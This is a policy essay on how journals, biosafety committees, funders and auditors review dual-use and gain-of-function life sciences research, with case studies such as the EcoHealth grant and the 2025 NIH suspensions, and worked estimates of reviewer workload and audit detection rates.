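Few life sciences journals had a written policy on dual-use papers when David Resnik and colleagues surveyed them. They wrote to 400 randomly chosen journals and received 155 replies (39%). According to *One Study, Two Paths*, a 2012 article, only 12 of the journals that replied (7.7%) had a written policy. Nine had reviewed a dual-use paper in the previous five years. One editor had handled dual-use manuscripts without having heard the term, and another seemed to think that a dual-use policy meant using two methods of peer review. Journals with a policy were probably more likely to reply, so the true share may have been lower.

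Hurst and Bobier more recently looked at leading journals and found relevant policies at roughly half of those in the life sciences and 22% of those in AI. Comparing their results with Resnik's survey doesn't show how much practice has improved, because he sampled journals at random and they chose prominent ones.

Journal policies also don't show how well editors recognize a dangerous paper. As a rough comparison, the AI model in the preprint study by Sharma and colleagues flagged dual-use content at a rate equivalent to about 0.5% of all the preprints they collected, more than ten times the share that Nature's publisher picked out. Much of this gap may come from the method, since the model scored any relevant content in a title or abstract, while an editor asks whether the whole paper is dangerous. Still, editors who had never heard of dual-use research were probably missing some dangerous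 papers.

Rappert suggests several other reasons why reviewers find so little. They judge papers one at a time, and almost any result looks like a small step beyond published work. They ask for evidence of a risk but take the benefits of research for granted. Few know anything about what terrorists want or could do. He does not think the low numbers prove that scientists are indifferent. In a 2007 survey by the National Research Council and the American Association for the Advancement of Science, nearly one in six respondents said they had changed their research or how they shared it because of worries about bioterrorism. Only 16% of those invited completed the survey, and people who cared about the subject were probably more likely to do so. But if even a much smaller share of scientists in general have made such changes, some dangerous results never reach an editor.

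In a recent commentary, Resnik asks journals to be more open about how they review dual-use papers. *COVID‐19 and the boundaries of open science and innovation* proposes publishing the reviewers' reasons alongside the paper. This would let outsiders judge decisions to publish, but they still wouldn't see refusals.

### Preprints and other ways round

A researcher who expects trouble from a journal can post the work on a preprint server instead. Staff at bioRxiv, the main server for biology, screen submissions, but they put speed ahead of the detailed risk assessment that some journals carry out, according to Sharma and colleagues. Their model flagged one preprint on how bat coronaviruses might spread to people. The study had a legitimate public health purpose, but its abstract included technical detail that would probably have prompted further review at an ASM journal.

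Researchers can still publish a paper that a journal refuses. Imperiale and Casadevall point to predatory journals, which will print almost anything for a fee, and US export rules generally let scientists post unrestricted research online. Inder Verma, then the editor of *PNAS*, asked the National Academies what a journal should do about a paper that was already public on a preprint server before any referee had seen it. Refusing the paper then would punish the authors but leave the information public.

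*Preprinting Microbiology*, a 2017 article, called on preprint servers to adopt the kind of dual-use screening that microbiology journals already had. Sharma's team proposes a lighter approach in which authors would tick boxes to declare dual-use content. Journals could also leave abstracts open but give only verified researchers access to sensitive methods, as some databases of human genetic data already do. Checkboxes would take almost no effort, but they depend on authors recognizing the problem and being willing to admit it.

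More than 100 researchers have endorsed a similar approach to certain infectious disease data, which they want governments to protect as they protect health records. As Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026) notes, nobody can recall such data once it is on the open web. The same is true of a model's weights, the numbers set during training. Anyone who downloads them gets a working system instead of a description of one.

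### What the 2026 policy asks of editors

The July 2026 policy, which does not bind journals, suggests that editors "could consider" giving manuscripts on potential dangerous gain-of-function (DGOF) research a stricter review than ordinary peer review. If a journal tells authors to identify such work in their cover letters, they must describe the precautions they took, any limits on information that came with their funding, and whether their institutional review entity has reviewed the project. Otherwise, the editor may learn none of this unless the project's risk mitigation plan required the researchers to warn publishers before submitting.

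The First Amendment partly explains why the wording is so mild. According to the National Academies, it strongly limits the government's power to stop people from communicating research the government did not fund, even research that could help a bioterrorist. The government has more freedom to attach conditions to research it funds, so a limit on publication is most likely to survive a legal challenge if the researcher accepts it with the grant. The limit then binds researchers wherever they submit the paper, including to a preprint server or a foreign journal.

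Some scientists outside the United States want funders, referees and journals to be more active gatekeepers. They call for this in a March 2026 article in *PLOS Biology*, according to the European Biosafety Association's summary, *Measures to strengthen international biosafety and biosecurity practices* (2026). They also urge researchers to adopt a new reporting standard for work at BSL-3 and BSL-4. Such a standard would help editors judge whether a laboratory had worked safely, but not whether to publish the result.

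### The case for earlier review

The National Academies found that intervening early was "more appropriate and likely to be more effective" than waiting for publication. An editor can decide how to handle a finished experiment but, unlike the reviewers of a proposal, cannot ask for a safer one before it takes place. Declining to print the paper also doesn't make a laboratory accident any less likely.

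Reviewers often have plenty of warning. Rappert points out that the 2005 papers on the 1918 influenza virus followed a long series of funded and published studies, so officials could have asked years earlier whether they wanted the work completed. Michael Imperiale told the National Academies it was unfair to expect journals to screen for dual-use research of concern, because neither editors nor referees had the training. He wanted funding agencies to identify such projects at the start.

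An earlier review can also include a plan for publication. *Proposed Changes to U.S. Policy on Potential Pandemic Pathogen Oversight and Implementation* (Inglesby and Lipsitch, 2020) argues that the government should publish its reviews of enhanced-pathogen research in advance. *Living Framework and Guidelines for Information Disclosure in Biosecurity* (Atanda, Nicotra and colleagues, 2025) proposes a procedure for RAND's own biosecurity research that assesses information hazards before, during and after a project. Reviewers score the probability and impact of misuse on five-point scales, and the combined result places the work in one of four categories, from no risk to critical risk. Researchers may often continue with a high-risk project if they agree to withhold some methods or data, and reviewers would rarely stop one altogether.

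The main objection to advance review is that it can't catch results nobody expects. The mousepox researchers were trying to develop a contraceptive, and a committee reading their proposal could easily have approved it. But the researchers later said that earlier work by others had already pointed to the same danger, so a well-informed reviewer might have seen it coming. The 2026 policy's requirement to stop and report unexpected DGOF research should also catch some surprises months before a manuscript exists, provided that the researchers recognize them.

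A better argument for keeping review at journals is that some research never goes before a committee. In 2005 two researchers published a mathematical model of how botulinum toxin might pass through the American milk supply. They did no laboratory work, so a biosafety committee had no reason to review the project. Purely computational research like this and much privately funded work largely escape federal review, so a journal editor may be the first outsider to see them.

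Editors also have the least help with these papers, because they have no assessment from an earlier reviewer. The National Academies found in 2017 that editors had no systematic way to get advice from government experts, and Imperiale and Casadevall have argued for a national board that would help journals decide. The ITPRB won't fill that role, because it reviews only funding proposals.

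## When did reviewers serve the people they were reviewing?

Critics of biosafety committees and funding agencies often say that scientists have captured their reviewers, but they use "captured" for at least four different problems. A member may stand to gain personally from a project. A committee may depend on the institution that appoints it. Reviewers with nothing to gain may still see research the way applicants do, because they belong to the same profession. Finally, political superiors may want a particular answer, in which case the reviewers serve a patron and the applicants may lose out. Fixing one of these problems can make another worse.

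### Conflicts of interest and dependence on an employer

Conflicts of interest are hard to avoid on a local biosafety committee because the members who understand a field usually have projects in it. The standard safeguard is recusal, in which a member declares a stake and stays out of the decision. Some members declare their interests, as the chair at Texas A&M University-San Antonio did in 2025. But nobody knows how large the problem is, because minutes can't show how many interests go undeclared or whether members go easier on a colleague's protocol after the colleague leaves the room.

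A committee can depend on its institution even if no member has a personal stake, because the university appoints the members, employs most of them and receives the grant. According to *Repositioning Biosafety From a Compliance Burden to National Strategic Infrastructure*, people often treat biosafety as a burdensome compliance requirement instead of a way to manage risk. A university that sees biosafety this way has little reason to give its committee the staff and backing it needs to refuse a senior professor.

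Dependence can also be commercial. Some companies sell IBC review as a service, mainly for clinical trials of gene therapies, and the trial's sponsor often pays. These companies have an obvious motive to please customers who might come back. That isn't evidence that they make bad decisions, and a company that reviews many similar trials may know the subject better than a university committee that sees one a year. Sending the same protocols to both kinds of committee would be a fair way to compare their decisions.

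The best-documented dispute about reviewers' dependence began at Boston University in October 2022. Scientists there had made a hybrid of the omicron variant and an older variant of the COVID-19 virus to find out why omicron was relatively mild. The hybrid killed 80% of the infected mice in one experiment, while omicron killed none, according to Gillum and Vogel (2022). The university responded in *NEIDL Researchers Refute UK Article about COVID Strain* that the work had made the virus less dangerous, presumably compared with the original strain.

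The argument then turned to who should have known about the experiment beforehand. The laboratory's director, Ronald Corley, said the university had not cleared it with NIH because the university had paid for it (Branswell, 2022, *BU lab wasn’t required to clear potentially controversial study with NIH*). But the scientists' preprint credited NIH grants, and on 20 October NIH (2022) wrote to the university about five of them. Five days later Waters (2022), the university's head of research, replied that the scientists should not have cited three of the five, because the work neither arose from those grants nor fell within their scope. The other two had paid for instruments, and she thought it right to cite them.

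That distinction mattered because the P3CO rules covered only HHS-funded research. Scientific American's *Which COVID Studies Pose a Biohazard?* found it unclear whether the study had broken any rule. Offord's *US Agency to Look into Project on Modified Coronavirus* quotes a statement in which Corley himself called it "a murky world". The biodefence specialist Gregory Koblentz told Zimmer and Mueller (2022) that the government should be providing guidance.

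This is weak evidence of a captured committee. The IBC that approved the work included local residents, and the Boston Public Health Commission, which the university does not control, also approved it. The problem was that the university decided for itself whether the experiment needed federal review, and a "yes" would have delayed its own scientists. It could give a plausible "no" in good faith. The 2026 policy partly closes this gap, because institutions with federal life sciences money must now check all their life sciences research against the definitions, whoever funds it.

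### The EcoHealth Alliance grant

Reviewers who share the applicants' outlook are harder to identify, since they may break no rule and gain nothing. Critics most often cite a grant to EcoHealth Alliance, a New York nonprofit that studied how diseases pass from wildlife to people. In 2014 the National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases (NIAID), the part of NIH that funds most of its pathogen research, gave EcoHealth money to study bat coronaviruses. EcoHealth passed some of it to the Wuhan Institute of Virology. The HHS Office of Inspector General's audit, *The National Institutes of Health and EcoHealth Alliance Did Not Effectively Monitor* (2023), reconstructs what happened.

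NIAID staff noticed the risk in May 2016, when they read in a progress report that EcoHealth planned to infect mice with hybrid coronaviruses. They wrote that the work appeared to fall under the 2014 funding pause, and that they would withhold the next round of money until EcoHealth explained itself. But *NIH committee green-lighted Wuhan coronavirus experiments despite concerns, emails show*, by the advocacy group U.S. Right to Know, reports that the Chinese collaborators had already made some of the hybrids by then.

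EcoHealth's president, Peter Daszak, replied on 8 June that the hybrids differed too much from the SARS virus to count, and that nobody had ever shown their parent virus to infect people. He also proposed that the scientists stop work on any hybrid that grew more than ten times as well as its parent, and tell NIAID. On 7 July NIAID accepted his arguments and adopted his rule, according to notes that congressional staff took from the emails and shared with The Intercept for *NIH Officials Worked With EcoHealth Alliance to Evade Restrictions on Coronavirus Experiments* (2021). In July 2018 NIAID reviewed the grant again, under the new P3CO framework, and cleared it again.

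EcoHealth's next progress report was due in September 2019. NIH's procedures required it to follow up on a late report within 30 days, but it did not ask for this one until July 2021. When the report arrived that August, NIH concluded that one virus had exceeded the growth limit and that EcoHealth should have reported this immediately. Daszak disagreed, saying that EcoHealth had described the experiment in its April 2018 report and that no one at NIH had responded. He also argued that the figures measured genetic material, not live virus, and that the difference had disappeared by the end of the experiment. Outside virologists told The Intercept they did not accept these distinctions. The HHS Office of Inspector General did not judge the science. It agreed with NIH that a progress report isn't immediate notification, but it found no evidence that NIH had ever defined how and when EcoHealth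 should notify it.

Richard Ebright, a molecular biologist at Rutgers University and a long-standing critic, compared NIH to a teacher who lets a pupil set and mark his own homework. The comparison is a little unfair to the stop rule, because applicants often know best which result would be surprising, and a reviewer can sensibly adopt a good limit that an applicant suggests. But someone else must then check the results against it. Daszak's best defence, that EcoHealth reported the experiment in April 2018, is damaging to NIH. If it is true, NIAID cleared the grant three months later with a possible breach of the rule already in its files.

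The virologist Jesse Bloom pointed out that EcoHealth had contradicted itself. It justified the project by arguing that viruses quite different from SARS might cause a pandemic, then argued that its hybrids were safe because they were quite different from SARS. NIAID funded the project for the first reason and exempted it from the pause for the second. The contradiction should have troubled the reviewers, but reviewers who believed in the research could easily have missed it.

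NIH's stated view was that research on enhanced pathogens is risky, but so is being unprepared for the next pandemic. That is reasonable, but an agency whose mission is to fund such research may weigh the two risks differently from the public. NIAID had told its staff to err on the side of inclusion. In 2020, however, staff who noticed a possible problem in another EcoHealth proposal asked for more information and cleared it within a week, without sending it to NIAID's in-house committee. The auditors recommended that NIH check whether staff were following the instruction.

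Inattention and outside pressure explain the rest of the record better than simple favouritism does. In April 2020 NIH cancelled the original grant, after raising concerns that the Wuhan institute might have been involved in releasing the COVID-19 virus. It gave a reason that the regulations did not allow and didn't mention EcoHealth's right to appeal. Less than eight weeks later, it awarded EcoHealth a new grant worth about $3 million. In July it reinstated the original grant and immediately suspended it. An agency devoted to EcoHealth would not have cancelled the first grant so carelessly, nor would NIH have made the new award so soon if it thought EcoHealth unsafe. At a later U.S. House hearing, the chairman announced that EcoHealth faced an immediate government-wide suspension while officials considered whether to bar it from federal money.

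The distance also made oversight harder. After the outbreak, the Wuhan institute stopped cooperating, and EcoHealth could not get the institute's laboratory records. *Stopping High Risk Life Sciences Research Policy* (2026), a summary from ASPR, the HHS office for health emergencies, describes new rules that ban federal funding for potentially threatening research in countries with inadequate oversight. Agencies may fund other risky research abroad only after assessing whether the foreign institution can supervise it.

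### The suspensions of 2025

NIH had to identify the projects covered by the executive order of May 2025. NIH's *Implementation Update* (2025), issued on 18 June, announced terminations and suspensions in response to guidance from the White House science office. Grant holders had until the end of the month to declare whether their work complied, according to the Washington Examiner's *NIH terminates risky ‘gain of function’ research ‘effective immediately’*. NIH also had NIAID staff search its grants.

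NIH has publicly confirmed, in a post that appears in OncoDaily's *The Full List of Potential dGOF Projects was Ordered for Pause*, that staff listed the projects that might qualify but then "inappropriately" judged which ones did and shortened the list. Matthew Memoli, NIH's principal deputy director, ordered them to submit the full list for a temporary pause.

Treatment Action Group (2025), which campaigns for research on tuberculosis (TB) and HIV, counted more than 40 suspended awards, at least 22 of them on TB. The group cited a Washington Post report that Memoli had added to the list nearly a dozen TB studies that NIH's reviewers considered safe. Twelve of the TB awards were listed because of drug resistance. According to the group, most of the suspended studies used common techniques to find out how the bacterium resists drugs or survives treatment, and some aimed to weaken it. A letter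 from Memoli to the White House named another 172 awards for possible suspension.

Both sides therefore agree that a senior official overruled the staff, but they disagree about whether the staff should have been judging the projects. NIH's position has some logic, because someone asked to list every possible case should not quietly drop the ones he thinks are harmless, and a short pause does less harm than a pandemic. But for projects that still count as potential DGOF research, the pause has lasted more than a year. The critics have interests too. Treatment Action Group wants more TB research, and the microbiologists' society ASM, which argued in a letter that the suspended work was already under close review, represents the people who do it. Outsiders would need to see the staff's reasons for dropping each project, and Memoli's for restoring it, to tell whether the decisions were made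 out of caution or obedience.

NIH's reviewers had also lost some protection from political pressure. By late June 2025 the agency had nine political appointees, up from four a year earlier, and one had replaced a chief of staff with almost 40 years' service (Undark, 2026). KFF Health News' *Changes at NIH Give Political Appointees Greater Power To Fund or Block* reports that in August the director told NIH's institutes not to rely on outside experts' merit rankings when deciding what to fund. Scientific American later counted 16 of the 27 institutes and centres without a permanent director. An acting director is probably less able to refuse an instruction, though none of this proves that politics determined which TB grants NIH paused.

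### What a low refusal rate can show

An honest committee could have refusal rates as low as those in GAO's 1987 survey, so low rates don't prove capture, though people often read them that way. Suppose 2% of protocols are too dangerous in any form and a perfect committee refuses every one. Its refusal rate would be only two percentage points higher than that of a committee that approves everything, and it would have about a 13% chance of refusing none of its first 100 protocols.

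Hazards may be rare, or applicants may fix the problems before the vote. Both explanations can be tested if committees keep the first draft of each protocol as well as the approved version. Independent experts could then judge both versions without knowing the committee's decision.

| Explanation for few refusals | First drafts | Approved versions |
|---|---|---|
| Hazards are rare | Nearly all acceptable | Nearly all acceptable |
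| Applicants fix problems before the vote | Many unacceptable | Nearly all acceptable |
| Reviewers favour applicants | Some unacceptable | Many of the same problems remain |
| Reviewers lack skill or time | Some unacceptable | Some problems remain, and some changes were needless |

Favouritism and incompetence would look similar in a small sample, but the direction of the mistakes would help to distinguish them. A biased committee errs mostly in the applicant's favour, while an overworked one also requires changes to proposals that were fine. It would also be useful to know whether senior professors and large grants get easier treatment. The count should include withdrawn proposals, since a researcher who drops an experiment after a hostile question has in effect been refused.

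If the independent experts come from the committee's own profession and share its assumptions, they will agree with the committee for the same reasons, and the test won't show whether the committee's judgement was good. The panel would need some members from outside the field, such as security analysts, and the organizers would have to report separately where those members disagreed with the ones from inside it.

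A campus that re-reviews its old approvals, as Virginia Tech did after NIH intervened, already has much of the data and could count how many decisions changed. Public minutes alone won't be enough, because they usually record the version that passed.

### Can scientists police themselves?

The rules that IBCs apply came out of a 1975 conference that scientists held at Asilomar, California, in response to public concern about recombinant DNA (White, Lewis and Kuhn, 2016, *Emerging technologies and bio-threats*).

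Self-governance makes most sense for accidents. Laboratory workers are usually the first people an escaped organism would infect, so they have a strong reason to want good containment, and their colleagues know what good containment looks like. Deliberate misuse, by contrast, would harm strangers, perhaps years later, while the researchers get the grant and the publication now. Scientists also have no special knowledge of who might want to misuse a result. On this view, choosing more conscientious scientists isn't enough, because the profession as a whole has the wrong incentives. Senator Rand Paul has repeatedly introduced bills to have an independent agency review risky projects before the government funds them.

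Defenders of self-governance reply that outsiders cannot judge what an experiment will do. This is a strong point, since even Godbold's three specialists often disagreed, and people without their training would probably have done worse. The 2025 suspensions are little evidence of whether outsiders are competent. Memoli is himself an influenza researcher, and he prevailed over staff who had examined the TB projects because he had more authority than they did.

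Much of the disagreement goes away if reviewers separate the question of what an experiment is likely to produce from the question of whether the likely benefit justifies the risk to everyone else. Only people with the right knowledge can answer the first. Virologists have no special authority on the second, and the lawyers and ethicists on the HHS panel could help with it.

The EcoHealth grant shows a weakness in that division of labour. NIAID decided that the hybrids were "not reasonably anticipated" to be more dangerous, and because of this technical finding, the HHS panel never weighed the work's benefits against its risks. If specialists alone control the technical finding, they can decide the question of public risk without anyone else considering it. Outsiders therefore need a way to challenge the finding, for example by asking a second group of specialists with no connection to the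 funder.

### The remedies compared

| Remedy | Problem it addresses | What it leaves in place |
|---|---|---|
| Unaffiliated members | Dependence on the institution | The institution usually chooses them, and many are scientists |
| Recusal | Conflicts of interest | Loyalty among colleagues and a shared outlook |
| Published names | Undeclared conflicts | Dependence; members may also face threats or pressure |
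| Independent board | Funders judging their own grants | A shared outlook and political pressure |

Unaffiliated members have the longest record, and it is mixed. GAO found that most chairs wanted to keep them but many thought they contributed little. The Boston case suggests that an outside body is a stronger check than an outside member, because a university can choose the residents who sit on its committee but not the staff of the city's health commission. Recusal is easy and worth having, but it works only on interests that someone has declared. It also doesn't help in cases like EcoHealth's, where the critics accuse the reviewers of sharing a point of view, not of taking money.

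Publishing committee members' names lets outsiders look for undeclared conflicts of interest. It can also endanger the members, which was one of HHS's reasons for keeping its panel's membership secret. Rebecca Moritz, the biosafety director at Colorado State University, told Undark that she was "all for transparency" unless it put intellectual property, security or a researcher's personal safety at risk. She added that some institutions were much more cautious than hers. A committee could publish its members' employers and qualifications without their names, though in a small field people would soon guess who they were.

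An independent board most directly addresses the problem of a funder reviewing its own grants. The new ITPRB, which the U.S. government describes as "public-facing", will advise on potential DGOF projects so that the assessment isn't left to the institute that wants to fund them. But taking the decision away from career staff also moves it closer to politicians, because the agencies that set up the board answer to the White House. A board like this might have caught the contradiction in EcoHealth's argument in 2016, but it might also have approved the full list of suspensions in 2025.

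At a shared compute facility, the states that paid for the machines would also apply to use them. Recusal could keep a state's nominees from reviewing its own jobs, but it would not stop two states from approving each other's.

Requiring written reasons would help with several of these problems. Anyone who cleared a project that a reviewer had flagged, or put one back on the list after a reviewer had cleared it, would have to explain why in a document that an auditor could read. NIAID would have had to explain in 2016 why it believed EcoHealth's argument about the hybrids, and Memoli would have had to justify each TB study he put back on the list.

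## How many proposals can a committee review well?

Written reasons, second opinions and audits take reviewers' time. Most members of an institutional biosafety committee (IBC) are scientists with their own research, and many committees have little paid help. How well they review depends partly on how many harmless proposals they have to read to find a dangerous one.

### Protocols, staff and waiting times

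Committees had a light workload in 1987. Just over half of the public-sector chairs in GAO's survey said their committee had reviewed five or fewer recombinant DNA proposals in the past year, and only 6% had reviewed more than 50. Roughly 87% thought members spent about the right amount of time on this work.

The most detailed recent figures come from individual universities. Indiana University's *Research Compliance Activity and Turn-Around-Time (TAT) Summary Report* shows that the IBC completed 375 reviews for the Bloomington campus in the year to June 2024. The full committee handled only 30 of them. The biosafety officer, who runs the campus safety programme, handled the other 345.

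| Type of request | Full committee: number | Median days to approval | Biosafety officer: number | Median days to approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New project | 10 | 57 | 22 | 26 |
| Change to a project | 7 | 39 | 189 | 4 |
| Renewal with changes | 13 | 39 | 134 | 5 |

The mean for new projects that went to the full committee was 88 days, so a few must have waited much longer than the median. Indiana University's quarterly medians two years earlier were 53 to 59 days. The committee usually reviewed a new project within about a month, and approval took several more weeks, probably because researchers had questions to answer. Iowa State University reports an average of four weeks, depending on how complete the protocol is and how efficiently the researcher responds.

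Waiting times don't measure effort, since a protocol can wait three weeks for a meeting and then get ten minutes of discussion. As a rough guide, suppose three members each spend four hours reading a protocol and 12 members discuss it for 20 minutes, for a total of 16 hours, or two working days. Indiana's 30 full-committee reviews would then take 60 days of work a year, or one working week for each of the 12 members. That workload is manageable only because the officer handles everything else.

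*The Evolving Landscape of Institutional Biosafety Committees and Biosafety Programs*, a national survey, found that 57% of institutions had at least one full-time employee for their biosafety committee, compared with 86% for the committees that oversee animal research and 85% for the boards that protect human subjects.

Gillum, Tran and colleagues (2024) surveyed biosafety professionals that spring for *Bridging biosafety and biosecurity gaps*. Of the 392 Americans who said how many biosafety professionals their institution had, 22% answered one or none and 35% answered five or more. These are shares of respondents rather than institutions, so they probably make large teams look more common than they are.

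Biosafety teams have grown over the past decade, but many of their members have other jobs. *Trends in Demographics Among Biosafety Professionals* found that the share of professionals working in teams of five or more rose from 21% in 2013 to 37% in 2024. In the same period, the share who spent no more than a quarter of their time on biosafety rose from about 25% to 39%. The paper gives the same figures on time for 2023 and 2024, so one set may be a mistake.

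### How the duties piled up

In 1987, 60% of the committees in GAO's survey reviewed only recombinant DNA research. Now most review other biological hazards too. *Overcoming regulatory gaps in biological materials oversight by enhancing IBC protocol review* (Rainer and Cook, 2016) calls this "scope creep" and gives an example from North Carolina State University. The university's animal care committee inspected a reptile facility, asked for a list of species, and learned that researchers were milking venom from cottonmouths, copperheads and several kinds of cobra.

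The IBC was responsible for judging the risk and brought in a herpetologist from the state zoo and a reptile curator from the state science museum. It checked how staff handled the snakes and whether local hospitals could treat a bite, then recommended returning some of the snakes to their owners, partly because of a lack of antivenom.

This seems to have been a good review, but it had nothing to do with the committee's federal duties. Rainer and Cook support the wider role because an IBC already has members from many fields. They also warn that the time commitment can be heavy and that academic departments may not reward it.

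Dual-use review reached the IBC in much the same way. When the 2014 DURC policy required institutions to have a review entity, its companion guide suggested the IBC as the most logical choice, though Rainer and Cook doubted that every committee had the security expertise. After the gain-of-function funding pause a month later, committees had another kind of research to identify, without clear federal guidance on what it included. In the 2024 survey, 52% of academic respondents said their workplace reviewed experiments for dual-use concerns even when the federal policy did not cover them.

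The extra duties rarely came with extra money. Participants at a 2024 workshop in Reno, analysed by Gillum and colleagues, listed unfunded administrative work among the main barriers to applying the new policy. According to *Repositioning Biosafety From a Compliance Burden to National Strategic Infrastructure*, the same project may also go through several reviews that reach conflicting decisions, without clear evidence that this improves safety. The white paper adds that risks often emerge between reviews, as staff change and experiments grow. Biosafety officers who spend more time on duplicate forms have less time to visit laboratories and notice these risks.

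### What the 2026 policy adds

Under the U.S. government's 2026 policy, institutions must check every life sciences proposal, train their researchers every year, and report any dangerous or potentially dangerous gain-of-function (DGOF) research that has other funding. NIH's *Release of U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) confirms that the enhanced review and reporting requirements apply to "all life sciences research". Researchers must also keep evaluating their work once it is funded. The institutional review entity (IRE) need not be the IBC, but the policy encourages institutions to put IBC members on it, so at many universities the same few people will probably do both jobs.

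NIH received 62,592 applications for research project grants in fiscal year 2025, up 12.9% from 55,418 the year before, according to its *Fiscal Year 2025 By the Numbers* (2026). This count excludes NIH's other types of grant and all other federal agencies. NIH used more than 31,000 volunteer reviewers that year to judge its applications (NIH 2026).

Most of these applications have nothing to do with dangerous pathogens, and checking one could take a few minutes. At ten minutes each, checking all 62,592 would take about 1,300 working days, or six full-time staff for a year. At an hour each, it would take 36 staff. The institutions that apply could together afford either number of staff. Deciding what to do with flagged proposals is harder.

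### Why most flags are false alarms

Suppose a funder receives 10,000 proposals a year and 20 of them are hazardous, meaning that a panel of experts with unlimited time would want to change or stop them. A quick screening catches 80% of the hazardous proposals and wrongly flags 5% of the others. The numbers work out as follows:

- hazardous proposals flagged: 80% of 20, or 16;
- harmless proposals flagged: 5% of 9,980, or 499;
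- total flags: 515, of which 3.1% are hazardous.

A screening that correctly clears 95% of harmless proposals therefore produces about 31 false alarms for every real one, because there are so many more harmless proposals. If a full review takes two person-days, reviewing the 515 flagged proposals would take 1,030 person-days, or about five full-time reviewers working 220 days a year. Those 515 full reviews would be 17 times as many as Indiana's committee did in 2024.

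Each of the five reviewers would see about 100 flagged proposals a year, and only three of them would be hazardous. Reviewers who have cleared 30 harmless proposals in a row may expect the next one to be harmless too, so the full review could miss some hazards as well.

These inputs are illustrative. The rate of 20 in 10,000 falls between the rates at which Nature's publisher (about four in 10,000) and Sharma's AI model (about 50 in 10,000) flagged papers as dual-use, though neither rate is a count of real hazards. The table changes one input at a time.

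| Change to the example | Flags | Hazardous proposals caught | Hazardous proposals missed | Person-days of full review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 515 | 16 | 4 | 1,030 |
| Screening catches 95% of hazards | 518 | 19 | 1 | 1,036 |
| False alarms fall to 1% | 116 | 16 | 4 | 232 |
| False alarms rise to 10% | 1,014 | 16 | 4 | 2,028 |
| 100 proposals are hazardous | 575 | 80 | 20 | 1,150 |
| Full review takes ten days | 515 | 16 | 4 | 5,150 |

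The workload depends almost entirely on the false alarm rate and the length of a full review. Catching more hazards adds very little work, because there are so few to catch. A funder with a fixed budget should focus mainly on reducing false alarms, but not by making screeners less suspicious. For example, if a stricter test for flagging cut false alarms to 1% but caught only half of the hazards, it would save about 800 person-days and miss ten hazardous proposals instead of four.

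Vague definitions matter for the same reason, because cautious screeners who are unsure of the rules will flag more harmless work. In the example, doubling the false alarm rate would mean hiring four or five more reviewers without catching any more hazards.

Under the original assumptions, screening at NIH's scale would produce about 3,200 flags a year and require 29 full-time reviewers. But an agency can judge scientific merit first and screen only the proposals it might fund, as the 2026 policy allows. NIH made 8,161 new or renewed research project awards in 2025. Screening that many proposals would produce about 420 flags and require four reviewers. The actual workload would be somewhat higher, because agencies consider more proposals than they fund.

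If all 420 went to the independent third-party review body (ITPRB), and it took the full 90 days on each, it would have about 100 cases open at any time. Many of the 420 would drop out once the researcher and the IRE examined them closely, and 5% may overestimate the false alarm rate for grants that are mostly about human disease. Even so, the ITPRB could receive more cases in a month than the four that the old HHS panel reviewed in total.

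A shared compute facility might receive requests much faster than a research funder does. If 10,000 requests arrived every month instead of every year, the same screening would require 56 full-time reviewers. This is only an argument by analogy, and the number of requests would depend on whether the operator treated each job as a request or approved whole projects.

### What a random audit catches

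In the example, screening misses four hazardous proposals, and each would go forward with a negative attestation. The ITPRB has the power to audit up to a quarter of these attestations. If it audited that many at random, each of the four would have a 25% chance of being audited. The chance of being caught could be lower, because the auditor might make the same mistake as the screener.

The chance that the audit leaves out all four is 0.75 × 0.75 × 0.75 × 0.75, or about 32%, so it would include at least one of them 68% of the time. On average, it would include one. A 10% audit would include at least one 34% of the time, and a 5% audit 19% of the time. If auditors recognized only half of the false statements they examined, a 25% audit would catch at least one 41% of the time.

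The screening leaves 9,485 proposals unflagged. Auditing a quarter of them, about 2,370, at two person-days each would occupy nearly 22 full-time staff, over four times as many as the full reviews need, and would find one more hazard on average. One-hour audits would need only one or two staff but would probably catch less.

Random audits are much better at revealing widespread problems than isolated ones. If ten attestations were false, a 25% audit would include at least one of them 94% of the time, so a clean audit would be good evidence that there weren't ten. It would be only weak evidence against one or two, since the audit would miss both of two false attestations 56% of the time.

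Audits may also deter false statements. Suppose an audit always detects a false attestation and the penalty is always the maximum, five years without federal life sciences money. If 25% of attestations are audited, a researcher who lies would lose an average of 15 months' funding. If 5% are audited, the average loss is three months, about the same as the ITPRB's review period. Even on these generous assumptions, a 5% audit would barely outweigh the temptation to avoid the wait. Most researchers would fear a five-year ban more than this average suggests, but a researcher who could plausibly claim an honest mistake might fear it less.

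An auditor could find more hazards per audit by concentrating on the laboratories most likely to have them. Suppose that three of the four false attestations came from the tenth of laboratories that work with serious pathogens. Auditing all 950 or so of those laboratories' statements would find three hazards with 40% as many audits as the 25% random audit. The policy authorizes the board to "randomly" review attestations, which may not allow this. Drawing a larger random sample from pathogen laboratories and a smaller one from the rest might satisfy the wording. The smaller sample would still be necessary to find hazards in unexpected places.

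### Exemptions, tiers and faster review

The oldest remedy is to exempt low-risk work, as the NIH Guidelines do. Some institutions check the exemptions anyway. Since January 2025, researchers at the University of Tennessee at Chattanooga have had to register exempt work and wait for a letter from the IBC before they start. Rainer and Cook explain that it can be easier to have researchers submit everything than to teach them which experiments are exempt. A short registration form takes little effort and catches mistaken exemptions.

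Exemptions may save less work than one would expect from the number of proposals exempted. Suppose the funder in the example exempts the 6,000 proposals that involve no biological agent. If false alarms were spread evenly, the number of flags would fall from 515 to 215. But screeners would rarely have flagged those 6,000, so the saving would be smaller.

Tiered review saves more time, because it shortens the review of proposals that do raise a flag. Indiana's biosafety officer already works this way, and decided 92% of the year's requests. In the example, suppose an experienced officer spends an hour on each of the 515 flags, clears 80% of the false alarms and wrongly clears 5% of the real hazards. The committee then has 115 proposals to review in full. Total review time falls from 1,030 person-days to about 290, and the officer wrongly clears, on average, less than one hazardous proposal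 a year. The committee could catch some of these by rechecking a random sample of the officer's clearances.

Expedited review shortens the wait for some applicants but doesn't reduce the committee's work. If the ITPRB finishes an urgent case in 30 days with the same members, other cases will wait longer. Iowa State shortens waits by adding subcommittee meetings. If there are enough applications, subcommittees meet on two other Tuesdays each month to review work that doesn't involve recombinant DNA.

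A funder could also hire more reviewers. If a full-time reviewer cost $200,000 a year with overheads, the five in the example would cost $1 million, less than two average NIH research project awards, which were about $675,000 each in 2025. People who know enough virology to do the job, and would rather review research than do it, are probably scarcer than the money to hire them. ABSA International (2026), an association of biosafety professionals, wants NIH to help by "professionalizing" IBCs and the careers of the people who run them.

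### AI-assisted review

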